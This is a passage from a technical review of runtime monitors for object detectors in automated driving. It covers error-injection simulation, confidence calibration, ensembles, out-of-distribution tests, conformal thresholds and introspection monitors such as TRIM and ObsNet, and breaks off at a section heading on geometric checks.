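Crash files cannot isolate the effect of a perception error, because nobody can repeat the same drive without the error. Nascimento and colleagues could make that comparison in their simulator. They ran 18,356 crossings of an intersection without traffic lights and injected perception errors into all but 8,695 of them. The driverless car started 250 m away and had to cross a one-way street on which five other cars had right of way and accelerated to as much as 54 km/h.

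A simplified controller decided when to cross. It predicted when the reported cars would occupy the intersection and listed the gaps between those times. It discarded the gaps that its own car could not reach within the speed limit, chose the nearest of the rest, and set the throttle and brake to arrive in the middle of that gap. An unreported car can make an occupied gap look free. A phantom car can lead the controller to reject a free gap and choose another.

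The team reports the effect of each error as an odds ratio. If *p* is the probability of a collision,

odds = p / (1 − p), odds ratio = odds with the error / odds without it.

The paper rounds the odds of a collision without injected errors to 0.01, but its other statistics imply about 0.013, or 13 collisions per 1,000 crossings. The odds ratio for missed objects is 5.20, which raises the odds to 0.068 and the collisions to about 63 per 1,000. The last column of the table applies the same conversion to each error.

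| Injected error | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Collisions per 1,000 crossings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 13 |
| Missed object | 5.20 (3.91–6.88) | 63 |
| Blind region | 4.92 (3.69–6.54) | 60 |
| Angular drift | 2.52 (1.94–3.27) | 32 |
| Phantom | 2.23 (1.53–3.17) | 28 |
| Latency | 1.81 (1.11–2.81) | 23 |
| Linear drift | 1.46 (0.68–2.74) | 19 |

These ratios understate the danger of an error that occurs, because many of the runs labelled as faulty had no error. The team set the probability of an error at 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50%. For permanent errors, the software made one random draw at the start of each run, so on average only about 18% of these runs had an active error. All the permanent-error runs together had an odds ratio of 3.86. If the other 82% collided as often as the baseline runs, about one in five of the runs with an active permanent error ended in a collision.

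The study also measured how close the driverless car came to the nearest other car, but these results are harder to accept. The minimum distance averaged 8.62 m in runs without injected errors and 1.73 m less in runs assigned a permanent error. If only 18% of the runs assigned a permanent error had an active one, the average would fall by only about 1.57 m, even if every active error reduced the distance to zero. Something other than the injected errors probably differed between the two groups. The collision figures look sounder, since error probabilities of 1% and 5% did not significantly change the odds of a collision.

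The results also depend heavily on how the traffic is arranged. Removing or inventing the first car in the line multiplied the odds by 6.09, but doing the same with the third car reduced them to 0.24 times the baseline. Rotating the perceived positions 25 degrees to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while rotations to the left had no significant effect. Nascimento and colleagues therefore treat the effect sizes as specific to this scenario and controller.

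For the same reason, the experiment does not show that missed objects are generally more than twice as dangerous as phantoms. All five other cars were on the cross street, so none could rear-end the driverless car when it braked for a phantom. A run in which the car stopped and never found a gap also counted as collision-free. On a busy road, a car that stops for a phantom can block traffic or cause a rear-end crash.

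## Can a detector's own confidence reveal its errors?

A detector attaches a confidence score to every object it reports, so the simplest monitor would flag low-scoring objects as possible errors. How well this works depends on what the scores mean. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines a detector as calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. Many detectors aren't calibrated in this sense, partly because training pushes scores towards the extremes.

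### Measuring and correcting the scores

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). According to *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026), Guo and colleagues introduced its modern form and concluded that deep networks are systematically overconfident. The version for detectors sorts the reported objects into bins by score. In each bin it compares the mean score with the precision, then averages the gaps, weighted by the number of detections:

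ECE = Σ (detections in bin / all detections) × |mean score − precision|.

Here is a hypothetical detector with 1,000 detections.

| Score range | Detections | Mean score | Correct | Precision | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2–0.4 | 200 | 0.30 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 200 | 0.50 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 200 | 0.70 | 110 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 400 | 0.90 | 320 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.04 |

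The weighted gaps add up to an ECE of 0.10, and the scores are too high in every bin.

Engineers can correct scores without retraining the detector. Temperature scaling converts a score *s* back to the network's raw output, ln(s / (1 − s)), divides it by a constant, and converts the result into a new score. With a constant of 1.6, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.80, which corrects the last row. But 0.50 stays at 0.50 and 0.30 rises to 0.37, which makes the first row worse. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits a step function to the data, requiring only that a higher old score never gets a lower new one.

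*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov et al., 2026) tested such corrections on a camera detector and a LiDAR detector with nuScenes data. Isotonic regression, fitted separately for each object class, reduced the ECE from 8.6% to 3.0% for the camera and from 15.5% to 1.9% for the LiDAR. On corrupted sensor data, the same corrections without refitting gave ECEs of 7.4% and 7.1%. These are more than double the values on clean data, but still below the uncorrected detectors' 13.0% and 22.5% on the corrupted data. Refitting would need labelled data from the new conditions.

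Calibrated scores can be used to estimate how many reported objects are hallucinations, without labels at run time. In *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) add up 1 − *p* over all reported objects, where *p* is the calibrated probability that an object is real. The sum is the expected number of hallucinations. In the earlier street scene with thirteen candidates, a threshold of 0.50 leaves eight reported objects whose scores total 6.28. If the scores were calibrated, the expected number would be 8 − 6.28 = 1.72, compared with one actual hallucination, the pole.

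The estimate does not identify which object is the pole. A single increasing correction also preserves the order of the scores, so the pole at 0.71 would still rank above the real cyclist at 0.62. In the nuScenes test, recalibration left the camera detector's average precision almost unchanged at 38.3%.

### Disagreement between repeated runs

A single confidence score can't distinguish an object that is hard to recognise from one that the network has never learned to judge. An ensemble helps tell them apart. Developers train several copies of a network from different random starting points and run them all on the same frame. The copies tend to differ only where the training data did not settle the answer. Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar effect with one network by running it several times and switching off a random share of its internal values each time.

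If *M* runs give an object the scores s₁ to s_M, the variance measures their disagreement:

mean = (1/M) Σ sₘ, disagreement = (1/M) Σ (sₘ − mean)².

An object with confidence scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7 has a mean score of 0.6 and a variance of 0.005. Another with scores of 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9 has the same mean but a variance of 0.09, so a monitor can treat its detection as less reliable.

Six runs need about six times the computation. The detector that Taylor and colleagues used takes 0.15 to 0.17 seconds per frame on a laptop's graphics processor, so six runs in succession would take about a second, in which a car on a motorway travels 30 m. Hardware in a vehicle can be much faster, and several processors can work in parallel, but the vehicle must still carry and power them. An ensemble also multiplies the computation needed for training. Dropout avoids that, and developers can also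 reduce the computation per frame by applying dropout only to the last layers, so that the earlier ones run once.

The nuScenes experiment suggests that the extra computation does not always help. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested an ensemble of six networks and, separately, six dropout runs. For the camera detector, the ensemble had an ECE of 9.1% and dropout had 9.5%, both slightly worse than the single uncorrected network. The ensemble's average precision also fell, from 38.3% to 33.2%.

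Much of the trouble came from merging the results. The software has to decide which boxes from different runs belong to the same object, and in crowded scenes it lumped neighbouring traffic cones and barriers together. It also deleted every box that appeared in only one run. Such a box may be a hallucination, but it may also be a pedestrian whom the other five networks missed, and a monitor for missed objects would need to keep it. The poor result is therefore partly due to the merging method, but a better method would not help with errors that all six networks share. If wheelchair users are almost absent from the training data, all six may miss one.

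### Tests for unfamiliar input

Another approach is to check whether the input resembles the training data. Inside a detector, each candidate object is a list of numbers, its features. A monitor can record the typical features of training objects and measure how far a new object is from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance *d*,

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ),

where *z* is the new object's feature vector, *μ* the mean over the training data, and Σ here the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together. With uncorrelated features, d² is the sum of the squared deviations, each in units of that feature's standard deviation. Suppose one feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and another has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. An object with the values 6 and 2.5 gives d² = 1² + 5² = 26. The second value is numerically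 closer to its mean but far more unusual.

Energy scores use the network's raw class outputs, f₁ to f_K, before their conversion into probabilities:

energy = −ln(exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K)).

In a network with three classes, the raw outputs 8, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.999. So do the outputs 2, −5 and −6, because softmax, the standard conversion to probabilities, depends only on the differences between outputs. The energies, which also depend on how large the outputs are, differ: −8.0 for the first set and −2.0 for the second. Networks tend to produce larger raw outputs for familiar inputs, so the second set's higher energy suggests that the input may be unfamiliar, which the probability does not show.

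These tests take little computation. Beemelmanns and colleagues estimated how densely the features of correctly detected training objects surround each new object, and used the result to adjust the new object's score. On a data-centre processor, the estimate took 0.6 milliseconds with a simple statistical model and 9 milliseconds with a neural one. With corrupted data, the adjustment reduced the camera's ECE only slightly, from 7.4% to 7.2%. It reduced ECE more, from 5.1% to 3.6%, when they trained and calibrated the detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore.

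Such a test can miss even an obvious change. *TERMon* (2026), a study of monitoring on small devices, used a distance test on eight monitored features to separate pictures of house numbers from the animal and vehicle photos that the image classifier was trained to recognize. The test flagged 4.9% of the house numbers. Some of the animal and vehicle photos were hard to classify and produced the same low confidence as the house numbers, so the two groups overlapped.

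### Unfamiliar is not the same as wrong

Even a perfect test for unfamiliar input would flag some correct outputs and miss some errors. A detector trained only on summer images may well recognise a pedestrian in a winter coat, so flagging that input as unfamiliar would be a false alarm. The same detector may miss a half-hidden pedestrian on a sunny street that looks like thousands in its training data, and the test would not flag the error. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that networks often get some of their own training examples wrong, even though these are the inputs most familiar to them.

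*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) therefore proposes a different target, the model's scope:

scope of f = {x : f(x) is the correct answer for x}.

A good monitor accepts inputs inside this set and rejects the rest. The set is specific to each network, so two detectors trained on the same data need different monitors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that tests based on uncertainty can also mistake a familiar but ambiguous input for an unfamiliar one, because they treat high uncertainty as a sign of unfamiliarity. Larger models and more data did not remove this confusion.

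*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) compares the images a monitor flags as unfamiliar with those a detector gets wrong. The detector finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft, and it made an error in 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic test images. One monitor checked whether an image's brightness, saturation, entropy and number of edges fell within the range of the training images. It flagged about 20% of the images the detector got wrong (4.1% of the test set) and about 19% of those it got right (15.0% of the test set), which is only slightly better than flagging images at random.

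The team then added light noise to the images. The detector was still right on 68% of them, but the monitor rejected 99.8%. The monitor caught every error, but most of the images it rejected were ones the detector had handled correctly. That might be acceptable on an aircraft if noisy images are rare.

A second monitor did better on the original images. It compared the detector's last-layer values for each reported box with ranges recorded from correct detections, and flagged 20% of the faulty images but only 8% of the correct ones. But under the strongest noise, when 82% of the images were faulty, it caught only about 6% of the faulty ones. One likely reason is that it examined only reported boxes, and when noise makes the detector miss the runway completely, there may be no box to examine.

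### Objects without a score

When applied to individual objects, confidence, disagreement and feature distance usually can't reveal an object that has no candidate box, because each measure needs a box. At a threshold of 0.50, the software in the street scene discards five candidates whose scores total 1.51. If the scores were calibrated, one or two of these candidates would be expected to be real objects. Two were real, the half-hidden pedestrian and the distant cyclist. The child behind the van adds nothing to the total because the software produced no candidate there.

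Taylor and colleagues lowered the score threshold of YOLOv8x, a large camera detector, to 0.001, which lets through almost anything the network proposes. Even then, 11% to 18% of the labelled objects had no matching box. Schotschneider and colleagues note that confident errors in unfamiliar scenes also limit monitors that rely on a detector's output.

The ECE doesn't reflect these misses either. The hypothetical detector above made 560 correct detections, and its ECE is 0.10 whether the scenes contained 600 real objects or 6,000, since the calculation uses only what the detector reported. Averaging the confidence scores over a frame gives a monitor a score even when the detector misses an object, but three clearly visible cars can produce a high average while the detector misses a child. In *TRIM*, the detector's confidence did worse than chance at identifying frames with missed objects.

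### Choosing a threshold that limits misses

Scores can still help to limit how many objects a system misses on average, even if they can't show which ones. Conformal risk control does this by choosing the score threshold on labelled data. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, build their method for object detectors on it. In its simplest form, the procedure has four steps:

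1. Set aside *n* labelled frames that played no part in training, the calibration frames.
2. For each possible threshold, calculate the share of real objects that the detector misses in each frame, and average these shares to get the miss rate *R*.
3. Choose the highest threshold that satisfies n/(n + 1) × R + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α, where *α* is the permitted miss rate.
4. Keep that threshold in operation.

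With 999 calibration frames and a limit of 5%, the condition is 0.999 × R + 0.001 ≤ 0.05, so *R* can be at most 0.04905, or about 4.9%. Suppose the detector produced these miss rates:

| Threshold | Measured miss rate | Left side of the condition | Within 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 7.80% | 7.89% | no |
| 0.30 | 5.60% | 5.69% | no |
| 0.25 | 4.95% | 5.05% | no |
| 0.20 | 4.60% | 4.70% | yes |

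The engineer would choose 0.20. The threshold of 0.25 just fails, although its measured miss rate is below 5%, because the condition also includes the next frame and treats everything in it as missed. Across 1,000 frames, a 5% limit allows the individual miss rates to add up to 50. The new frame uses up 1, which leaves 49 for the 999 measured frames. A smaller calibration set lowers the limit on the measured rate. With 99 frames the limit is 4.04%, and with fewer than 19 no threshold can meet the condition.

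The guarantee follows from comparing the real procedure with one in which the engineer also has the new frame's labels. With those labels, the engineer could choose the highest threshold that keeps the average miss rate over all 1,000 frames, including the new one, at or below 5%. If the new frame comes from the same source as the others, any of the 1,000 could equally well have been the new one, so its expected miss rate is also at most 5%. In the real procedure, the engineer doesn't have the new frame's labels and uses the worst possible miss rate for it instead. This gives the same threshold or a lower one, and a lower threshold cannot increase the misses.

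The guarantee requires a threshold low enough to satisfy the limit. The detector that Taylor and colleagues tested could not meet a 5% limit, because 11–18% of objects had no matching box at any usable score.

It also covers only what the engineer counts as a miss. In one test on general photos, Andéol and colleagues set a limit of 2%, measured 1.9%, and kept an average of 11.7 boxes per image. But this test compared only the number of boxes with the number of objects, so a detector that missed a pedestrian and reported a lamp post instead would have passed. Other applications count misses differently. *Conditional Conformal Risk Adaptation* (2025) limits the share of missed pixels, and *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) limits how often an alarm misses an image with fire or smoke. For a vehicle, counting an object as detected should at least require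 a box in the right place.

### The price in fog and at night

Taylor and colleagues did require a matching position and class. They applied the procedure to YOLOv8x and tested it on real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand. They set a limit of 20% on missed objects, which is lenient for a car. With a separate threshold for each kind of weather, the detector missed between 18.8% and 19.4% of the objects in new images. At these thresholds, it also produced 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

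A single threshold for all weather failed in fog, where the detector missed 25.1%. In repeat tests on 200 random divisions of the data, the fog result exceeded the limit 98% of the time. The guarantee covers only the average over all the weather in the calibration data, so it can hold despite failures in fog if results in rain or sand are better.

Night was harder. On BDD100K, another driving dataset, a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Separate night thresholds brought the miss rate back to 20% but produced 43 to 117 false detections per image. A planner could hardly steer with that many false detections, and the detector would still miss one object in five. Separate thresholds also work only if the system can identify the current conditions, and the team's camera-based weather estimators could not reliably identify fog.

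The team therefore proposes to set the price first. If an engineer accepts *λ* false detections to avoid one miss, discarding a box that is real with probability *p* has an expected cost of λp, and keeping it has an expected cost of 1 − p. The system should keep the box when

p ≥ 1 / (1 + λ).

For λ = 10, the rule discards boxes whose probability of being real, *p*, is below 9.1%. A separate model estimates *p* for each box from the detector's outputs. Its calibration error on BDD100K was 0.11 percentage points, but in the fog images, 17% of the boxes with estimates near 9.1% were real. Because those estimates were too low, the rule would discard boxes that it should keep. The method doesn't yet limit the miss rate, though the team plans to add a limit.

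### Declining to answer

The system can also abstain. *Beyond Confidence* (Kumar, Darabi et al., 2025) combines abstention with conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible classes instead of one. For each calibration object, the procedure computes −ln(p), where *p* is the network's probability for the true class. With 999 objects and a 5% error limit, the cut-off is the 950th smallest of these values. If it is 2.3, the system returns every class with a probability of at least 0.10. An object with probabilities of 0.55 for pedestrian, 0.30 for cyclist and 0.15 for pole gets all three labels, and a cautious planner can prepare for a pedestrian.

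The system abstains when an answer's uncertainty exceeds a second cut-off. The team chose this cut-off to maximise the difference between the shares of unreliable and reliable predictions that it rejects. As simulated weather worsened, abstentions rose from 13.5% of cases to 63.4%.

The tests used image and point-cloud classification, in which the network is given the object. A detector would first have to propose a candidate object before it could abstain, so this method doesn't help with the child behind the van. Abstention is also a problem in traffic, because a car that gets no answer for most objects in heavy rain needs some other safe way to continue or stop.

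### When operation differs from calibration

A conformal guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets and new frames. Andéol and colleagues stress that it does not apply to any particular frame, and that a guarantee for each frame is impossible without further assumptions. A detector could average a 5% miss rate by finding every object in 19 frames and none in the twentieth.

It also assumes that the detector will see the same mixture of frames on the road as in the calibration data, and that the 999 frames are roughly independent. At ten frames per second, they could all come from 100 seconds on one street, and would then contain far less information than 999 independent frames.

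When conditions shift, the guarantee is weaker. Taylor and colleagues explain that the limit rises by a penalty that depends on the total variation distance between calibration and operation, which is the largest difference between any event's probability in calibration and its probability in operation. Suppose 1% of the calibration frames show fog and the car then drives into a fog bank. The probability of fog rises from 0.01 to 1, so the distance is at least 0.99. The 5% limit rises to more than 100%, which guarantees nothing. Giving more weight to calibration frames that resemble the current one can help, but the weights are educated guesses because nobody knows the true distance during a drive.

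An attacker can deliberately break calibration's assumption that the next frame is a random draw by choosing a frame on which the detector fails. In their survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) describe adversarial inputs as changes designed to make a network fail with high confidence, and expect them to fool general-purpose monitors. Recording more traffic for calibration would not restore the guarantee, because ordinary traffic contains few or no adversarial frames.

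## Can a second network learn to recognise missed objects?

When a detector misses a pedestrian, there may be no confidence score to examine, but its inner layers have still processed the part of the scene where the pedestrian stands. In introspection, a second network uses the values inside those layers, called activations, to predict whether the detector has missed something in the current frame. This network is trained on frames where the misses have been identified using human labels.

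### How to train the monitor

The procedure has five steps:

1. Train the detector and freeze it, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on labelled frames, preferably ones from outside its training data, and save the activations of one or more layers.
3. Compare its output with the ground truth. Mark a frame 1 if the detector missed at least one object and 0 otherwise.
4. Train a second network to predict the mark from the activations.
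5. Choose an alarm cut-off on further labelled frames, then test the monitor on frames that neither network has processed before.

A layer's activations form a stack of maps, called channels. Each channel covers the whole scene and has high values where the layer responds to a particular pattern, such as an upright edge. The activations may contain a weak response to a missed pedestrian, but they also reflect general conditions in which misses are common, such as a crowded street. A monitor that relies on these conditions is estimating how difficult the scene is, and would raise the same alarm even if the detector found everyone.

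If faulty frames are rare, a monitor can have a low training error even if it never raises an alarm. Developers therefore give these frames more weight. Keser and Knoll multiply each faulty frame's contribution to the training error by the ratio of correct to faulty frames. With 850 correct frames and 150 faulty ones, a faulty frame counts 5.7 times as much as a correct one.

### From unfamiliar patterns to missed objects

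*Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018) proposed an early activation monitor built only from training examples that the network got right. For each one, it records which neurons near the output were on or off. During operation, it checks whether the current pattern is close to a recorded one by counting the neurons whose state differs. Because the monitor tests for unfamiliar input, it can miss errors on familiar-looking scenes.

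Other researchers trained networks to predict failures directly. Yatbaz and colleagues trace this work in *TRIM*. In 2018 Hecker and colleagues used camera images to predict when a network that steers a car was about to fail. In 2021 Rahman and colleagues predicted, for each frame, a detector's mean average precision (mAP), which is its AP averaged over the object classes. Such a monitor raises an alarm when the predicted mAP falls below a limit.

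Later work changed both the activations and the target. In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz and colleagues argued that raw activations can mislead a monitor. They set the weakest values to zero before giving the activations to the monitor, which reduced the share of errors it missed by 14% on a large set of driving images.

A frame can have a high mAP even when the detector misses objects. Suppose a frame contains one pedestrian and ten cars, and the detector finds the pedestrian and eight of the cars without any false detections. The AP is 1.0 for pedestrians and 0.8 for cars, so the mAP is 0.9. With a limit of 0.8, the frame passes even though the detector missed two cars. *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) therefore marked a frame as faulty whenever the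 detector missed any object.

They also moved from cameras to LiDAR. Far fewer than 1% of the activations in the LiDAR detectors' last layer were above zero, so removing the weakest ones made almost no difference. Earlier layers gave better results but required more computation. *Integrity Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues, 2024) added spatial filtering, which focuses the monitor on the regions that matter most for safety.

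### TRIM: adding the last second and a half

These LiDAR monitors judged each frame separately. TRIM also uses the preceding frames, because an object may disappear gradually behind another. Yatbaz and colleagues attached it to a frozen CenterPoint detector and tested it on LiDAR data from nuScenes, which has two annotated frames per second.

The team took activations from two early blocks of the detector, with 128 and 256 channels, and from a later stage with another 256. For each channel, the software computes five statistics over the whole map: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, 5th percentile and 95th percentile. That gives 5 × 640 = 3,200 numbers per frame. The best version omits the later stage and uses 1,920. A small network then converts the numbers from four successive frames, which span 1.5 seconds, into one alarm score.

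These statistics discard most of the information about a single pedestrian. In a map of 100 by 100 cells, a pedestrian who fills two cells accounts for 0.02% of the values. Those two cells hardly change the mean or the percentiles, and they change the maximum only if the response to the pedestrian is stronger than the response to every car in view. TRIM probably learns more about the difficulty of the scene than about the missed pedestrian.

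The team counted misses only in a corridor that extends 50 m ahead of the car and 5.5 m to either side. A road user there counted as found if the detector reported an object of the same class within 3 m, with a score above 0.1. This threshold is low, so a pedestrian detected with a score of 0.12 counts as found even if the planner discards everything below 0.3.

The team trained TRIM on 22,507 frames from 560 scenes and chose its settings using another 140 scenes. The test set had 6,019 frames from 150 further scenes, and 918 of those frames (15.25%) contained a miss.

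| Alarm score | AUROC | False-alarm rate at 95% recall |
|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence, one frame | 0.436 | 0.957 |
| Detector's confidence, four frames | 0.423 | 0.959 |
| Distance from the 50 most similar correct frames | 0.617 | 0.874 |
| Trained monitor, one frame | 0.686 | 0.818 |
| TRIM, four frames | 0.704 | 0.759 |

The last two monitors differ only in the number of frames, so the small improvement comes from the extra frames. To catch 95% of the faulty frames, TRIM also flags about 3,870 of the 5,101 correct ones, far too many for a driver to act on. The false-alarm rate falls to 0.502 at 80% recall and 0.239 at 50%. The team presents TRIM as an additional signal that needs little computation, which the timings support. The final network takes 0.159 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, and computing the statistics takes less than a millisecond on a graphics card.

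Even the small gain is somewhat uncertain. The score of 0.704 is the best of seven combinations of layers that the team compared on the test scenes, so it may be slightly too high. With all three sets of activations, using four frames raised the AUROC from 0.679 to 0.692 but left the false-alarm rate at 95% recall at about 0.83. The best version also scored 0.736 on the 140 scenes used to choose its settings, so moving to other scenes changed the result more than the extra frames did. Both monitors ran on the same test scenes, which makes the comparison fairer, but the reported error ranges reflect only variation between training runs, not the choice of scenes.

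TRIM can also predict misses ahead of time. With all three sets of activations, it scored 0.697 for misses half a second later and 0.668 for misses 2.5 seconds later. However, a pedestrian whom the detector misses now is often still missed half a second later, and the team acknowledges that such persistent errors may contribute to the result.

### Why confidence did worse than chance

An AUROC of 0.436 means that the faulty frame received the higher alarm score in fewer than half of the pairs. The confidence monitor raised the alarm when the highest confidence score in a frame was low. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest that this failed because faulty frames tend to contain more objects, which tends to raise the highest confidence score.

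Suppose a busy junction has twenty road users. The detector finds the nearest car with a confidence of 0.97 but misses a pedestrian. On a quiet road, it finds the only car with a confidence of 0.85. If the alarm score is one minus the highest confidence, the junction gets 0.03 and the quiet road 0.15, so the monitor wrongly ranks the quiet road as more likely to contain a miss. A busy frame also has more objects to miss. If the detector misses each object independently with a probability of 2%, the chance of at least one miss is 4% with two objects and 33% with twenty.

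Reversing the confidence alarm, so that it warns when the highest score is high, would give an AUROC of 1 − 0.436 = 0.564. That is better than chance, presumably because the reversed alarm picks out busy streets. I would want to know how well a monitor that only counts the reported objects performs, but the team did not include one.

 Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of TRIM's 0.704 comes from recognising busy streets.

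### Higher scores on different tasks

Two camera monitors from 2026 have much higher reported figures. Keser and Knoll built LFA, which averages each channel in four layers of the detector and learns how much weight to give each layer. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) introduces KGFP, which runs the image through DINO, a general-purpose image network trained without human labels, and compares the result with the detector's activations.

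KGFP condenses each network's output into a list of 64 numbers, *a* and *b*, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

Training raises the similarity for photos in which the detector found everyone and lowers it for photos in which it missed someone. The monitor raises an alarm when the similarity is below 0.843, which corresponds to an angle of about 33 degrees. Two unrelated lists of this length are usually almost perpendicular, so the team expects meaningless input to trigger an alarm by default.

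| Monitor | Input and detector | What makes a frame faulty | Monitor's training data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM (Yatbaz and colleagues) | LiDAR; CenterPoint | a missed road user in the corridor ahead | driving scenes, probably the detector's own training scenes | 0.704 |
| LFA (Keser and Knoll) | driving images; DETR or Faster R-CNN | a missed vehicle or person anywhere in the image | images held out from the detector's training | 0.716–0.912 |
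| KGFP (Zimmermann and colleagues) | general photos; YOLOv8 | a missed person | the detector's own training photos | 0.929 |

These figures don't show which monitor is best. LFA's score alone ranges from 0.716 to 0.912, depending on the detector and dataset. In the same tests, a monitor trained only on the detector's confidence scores reached 0.701 to 0.854. Much of LFA's high score is therefore due to the task itself. LFA's lead over the confidence-based monitor was 0.107 for Faster R-CNN on KITTI but only 0.007 for DETR on BDD100K.

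How researchers divide the data also matters. TRIM's team kept whole scenes together, so no test frame came from a scene used in training. Keser and Knoll divided KITTI's labelled images into 60% for training the detector, 20% for training the monitor and 20% for testing. If they split them at random, the training and test sets could contain images taken moments apart on the same street, which would make the test easier.

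A higher AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will miss fewer errors at a particular cut-off. For DETR on KITTI, LFA had the highest AUROC but failed to flag 21% of the faulty frames, compared with 6% for a monitor that used only the last layer.

### Creating failures for the monitor to learn from

A good detector makes few mistakes, so a monitor has few failures to learn from. Holding back more data for the monitor would help, but it would leave less for training the detector. In *Triggering Failures*, Besnier, Bursuc and colleagues (2021) solved this by creating failures artificially. Their monitor, ObsNet, checks a segmentation network, which assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects.

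The team selects a randomly shaped region of a training image and alters its pixels so that the segmentation network gets them wrong:

altered image = x + ε × sign(∇L) × Ω.

Here *x* is the original image and *L* measures the network's error. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase that error, ε is a small step, and Ω is 1 inside the region and 0 outside. ObsNet then learns to predict, from the image and the frozen network's activations, which pixels that network has classified wrongly. The image needs altering only during training.

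Besnier and colleagues tested ObsNet on objects absent from the training data. Training with the altered images raised its AUROC from 0.891 to 0.909 on street images with pasted-in animals, and from 0.897 to 0.927 on simulated streets with objects such as dinosaurs. On real photos with motorcycles and trains, the gain was smaller, from 0.817 to 0.828. This may be because an artificially disturbed patch produces different activations from a real motorcycle.

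A further test supports the basic idea of introspection. Without the altered images, ObsNet scored 0.891. Its score fell to 0.882 without access to the original image, but to 0.744 without access to the activations.

ObsNet's scores measure errors in pixels, so they are not comparable with TRIM's. Segmentation also makes the monitor's task easier in one respect, because every pixel gets a class. A missed child therefore leaves a patch of pixels wrongly labelled as road, which the monitor can examine. ObsNet also needs more compute than TRIM. It is about as large as the network it monitors, although it ran 21 times faster than 50 dropout runs.

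### When the monitor has the same blind spots

A monitor that reads only the detector's activations has no access to information the detector discarded before the monitored layer. Giving the monitor the original image, as ObsNet does, or another network's output, as KGFP does, can restore that information, but neither can reveal an object hidden from the camera, such as a child behind a van.

The two networks can also share gaps in their training data. If wheelchair users are rare in the recordings, the monitor has few examples of the detector missing them. Overall recall can hide this weakness. Suppose that 95 of 100 faulty frames contain common kinds of miss and the other five contain a missed wheelchair user. A monitor that flags 80 of the 95 and none of the five still has a recall of 80%. The published results for TRIM and LFA do not break down recall by the kind of object missed.

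Missing labels cause a related problem. If annotators and the detector both miss a distant cyclist, the frame counts as correct and the monitor learns not to raise an alarm. LFA also raised alarms on the KITTI images with the unlabelled vehicles and bicycle. Keser and Knoll suggest that it may be identifying perception gaps, but the detector had found those objects, so they are not evidence of a miss.

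Training the monitor on the detector's own training data adds another risk. A detector usually performs better on images it has learned from, so its failures there may be fewer and of a different kind from those on the road. KGFP's monitor was trained on such images. TRIM's probably was too, since its 700 training and validation scenes match the size of the nuScenes training set, which developers normally use for CenterPoint. The detector made errors in 14.1% of the frames from those scenes and 15.25% of the test frames, so at least the failure rate was similar.

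### New cities, weather and detectors

There is little evidence on how these monitors perform outside the conditions they were trained in. TRIM's training and test scenes come from the same dataset, recorded in Boston and Singapore, and the team leaves other datasets and detectors to future work. Keser and Knoll trained and tested LFA on KITTI and BDD100K separately. For Faster R-CNN, LFA gave the most weight to the second of the four layers on KITTI and to the third on BDD100K. A monitor moved from one dataset to the other might therefore rely on the wrong layers, but Keser and Knoll did not test this.

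Zimmermann and colleagues tested KGFP under distribution shift. They trained it on ordinary photos and applied it unchanged to cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade figures, tattoos and photos taken in bad weather. The average AUROC fell from 0.929 to 0.803, still well above chance.

The effect on missed people was much weaker. The team used the monitor to reject images, with a cut-off set for a false-alarm rate of 5% on ordinary photos, and measured the share of people the detector had found in the remaining images. Rejecting the flagged images raised this share from 64.3% to 84.5% on ordinary photos, but only from 29.1% to 34.2% across the six unfamiliar kinds of image. The paper's conclusion gives a figure of about 85% for both, which contradicts its results for the unfamiliar images.

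The bad-weather photos are the most relevant to driving. The detector missed 33.9% of the people in them without the monitor, and 28.6% in the images the monitor accepted. That is a relative reduction of 15.6%, compared with 56.6% on ordinary photos.

Moving a monitor to a new detector is harder still, because a channel that responds to upright edges in one network may respond to something else in another. The LFA and earlier LiDAR studies trained a separate monitor for each combination of detector and dataset. Retraining a detector can also change what its channels respond to, so a carmaker that updates its detector would have to retest the monitor and probably retrain it on the new version's failures.

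## Can geometry and time expose false or missing objects?

A monitor that reads a detector's activations works only with that detector. Other checks rely on facts that hold for any detector: a solid object blocks light, and it doesn't vanish for a tenth of a second or leap across the road. Software can test whether a detector's output fits these facts using the object list and data from a single sensor.

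### The shadow behind an object

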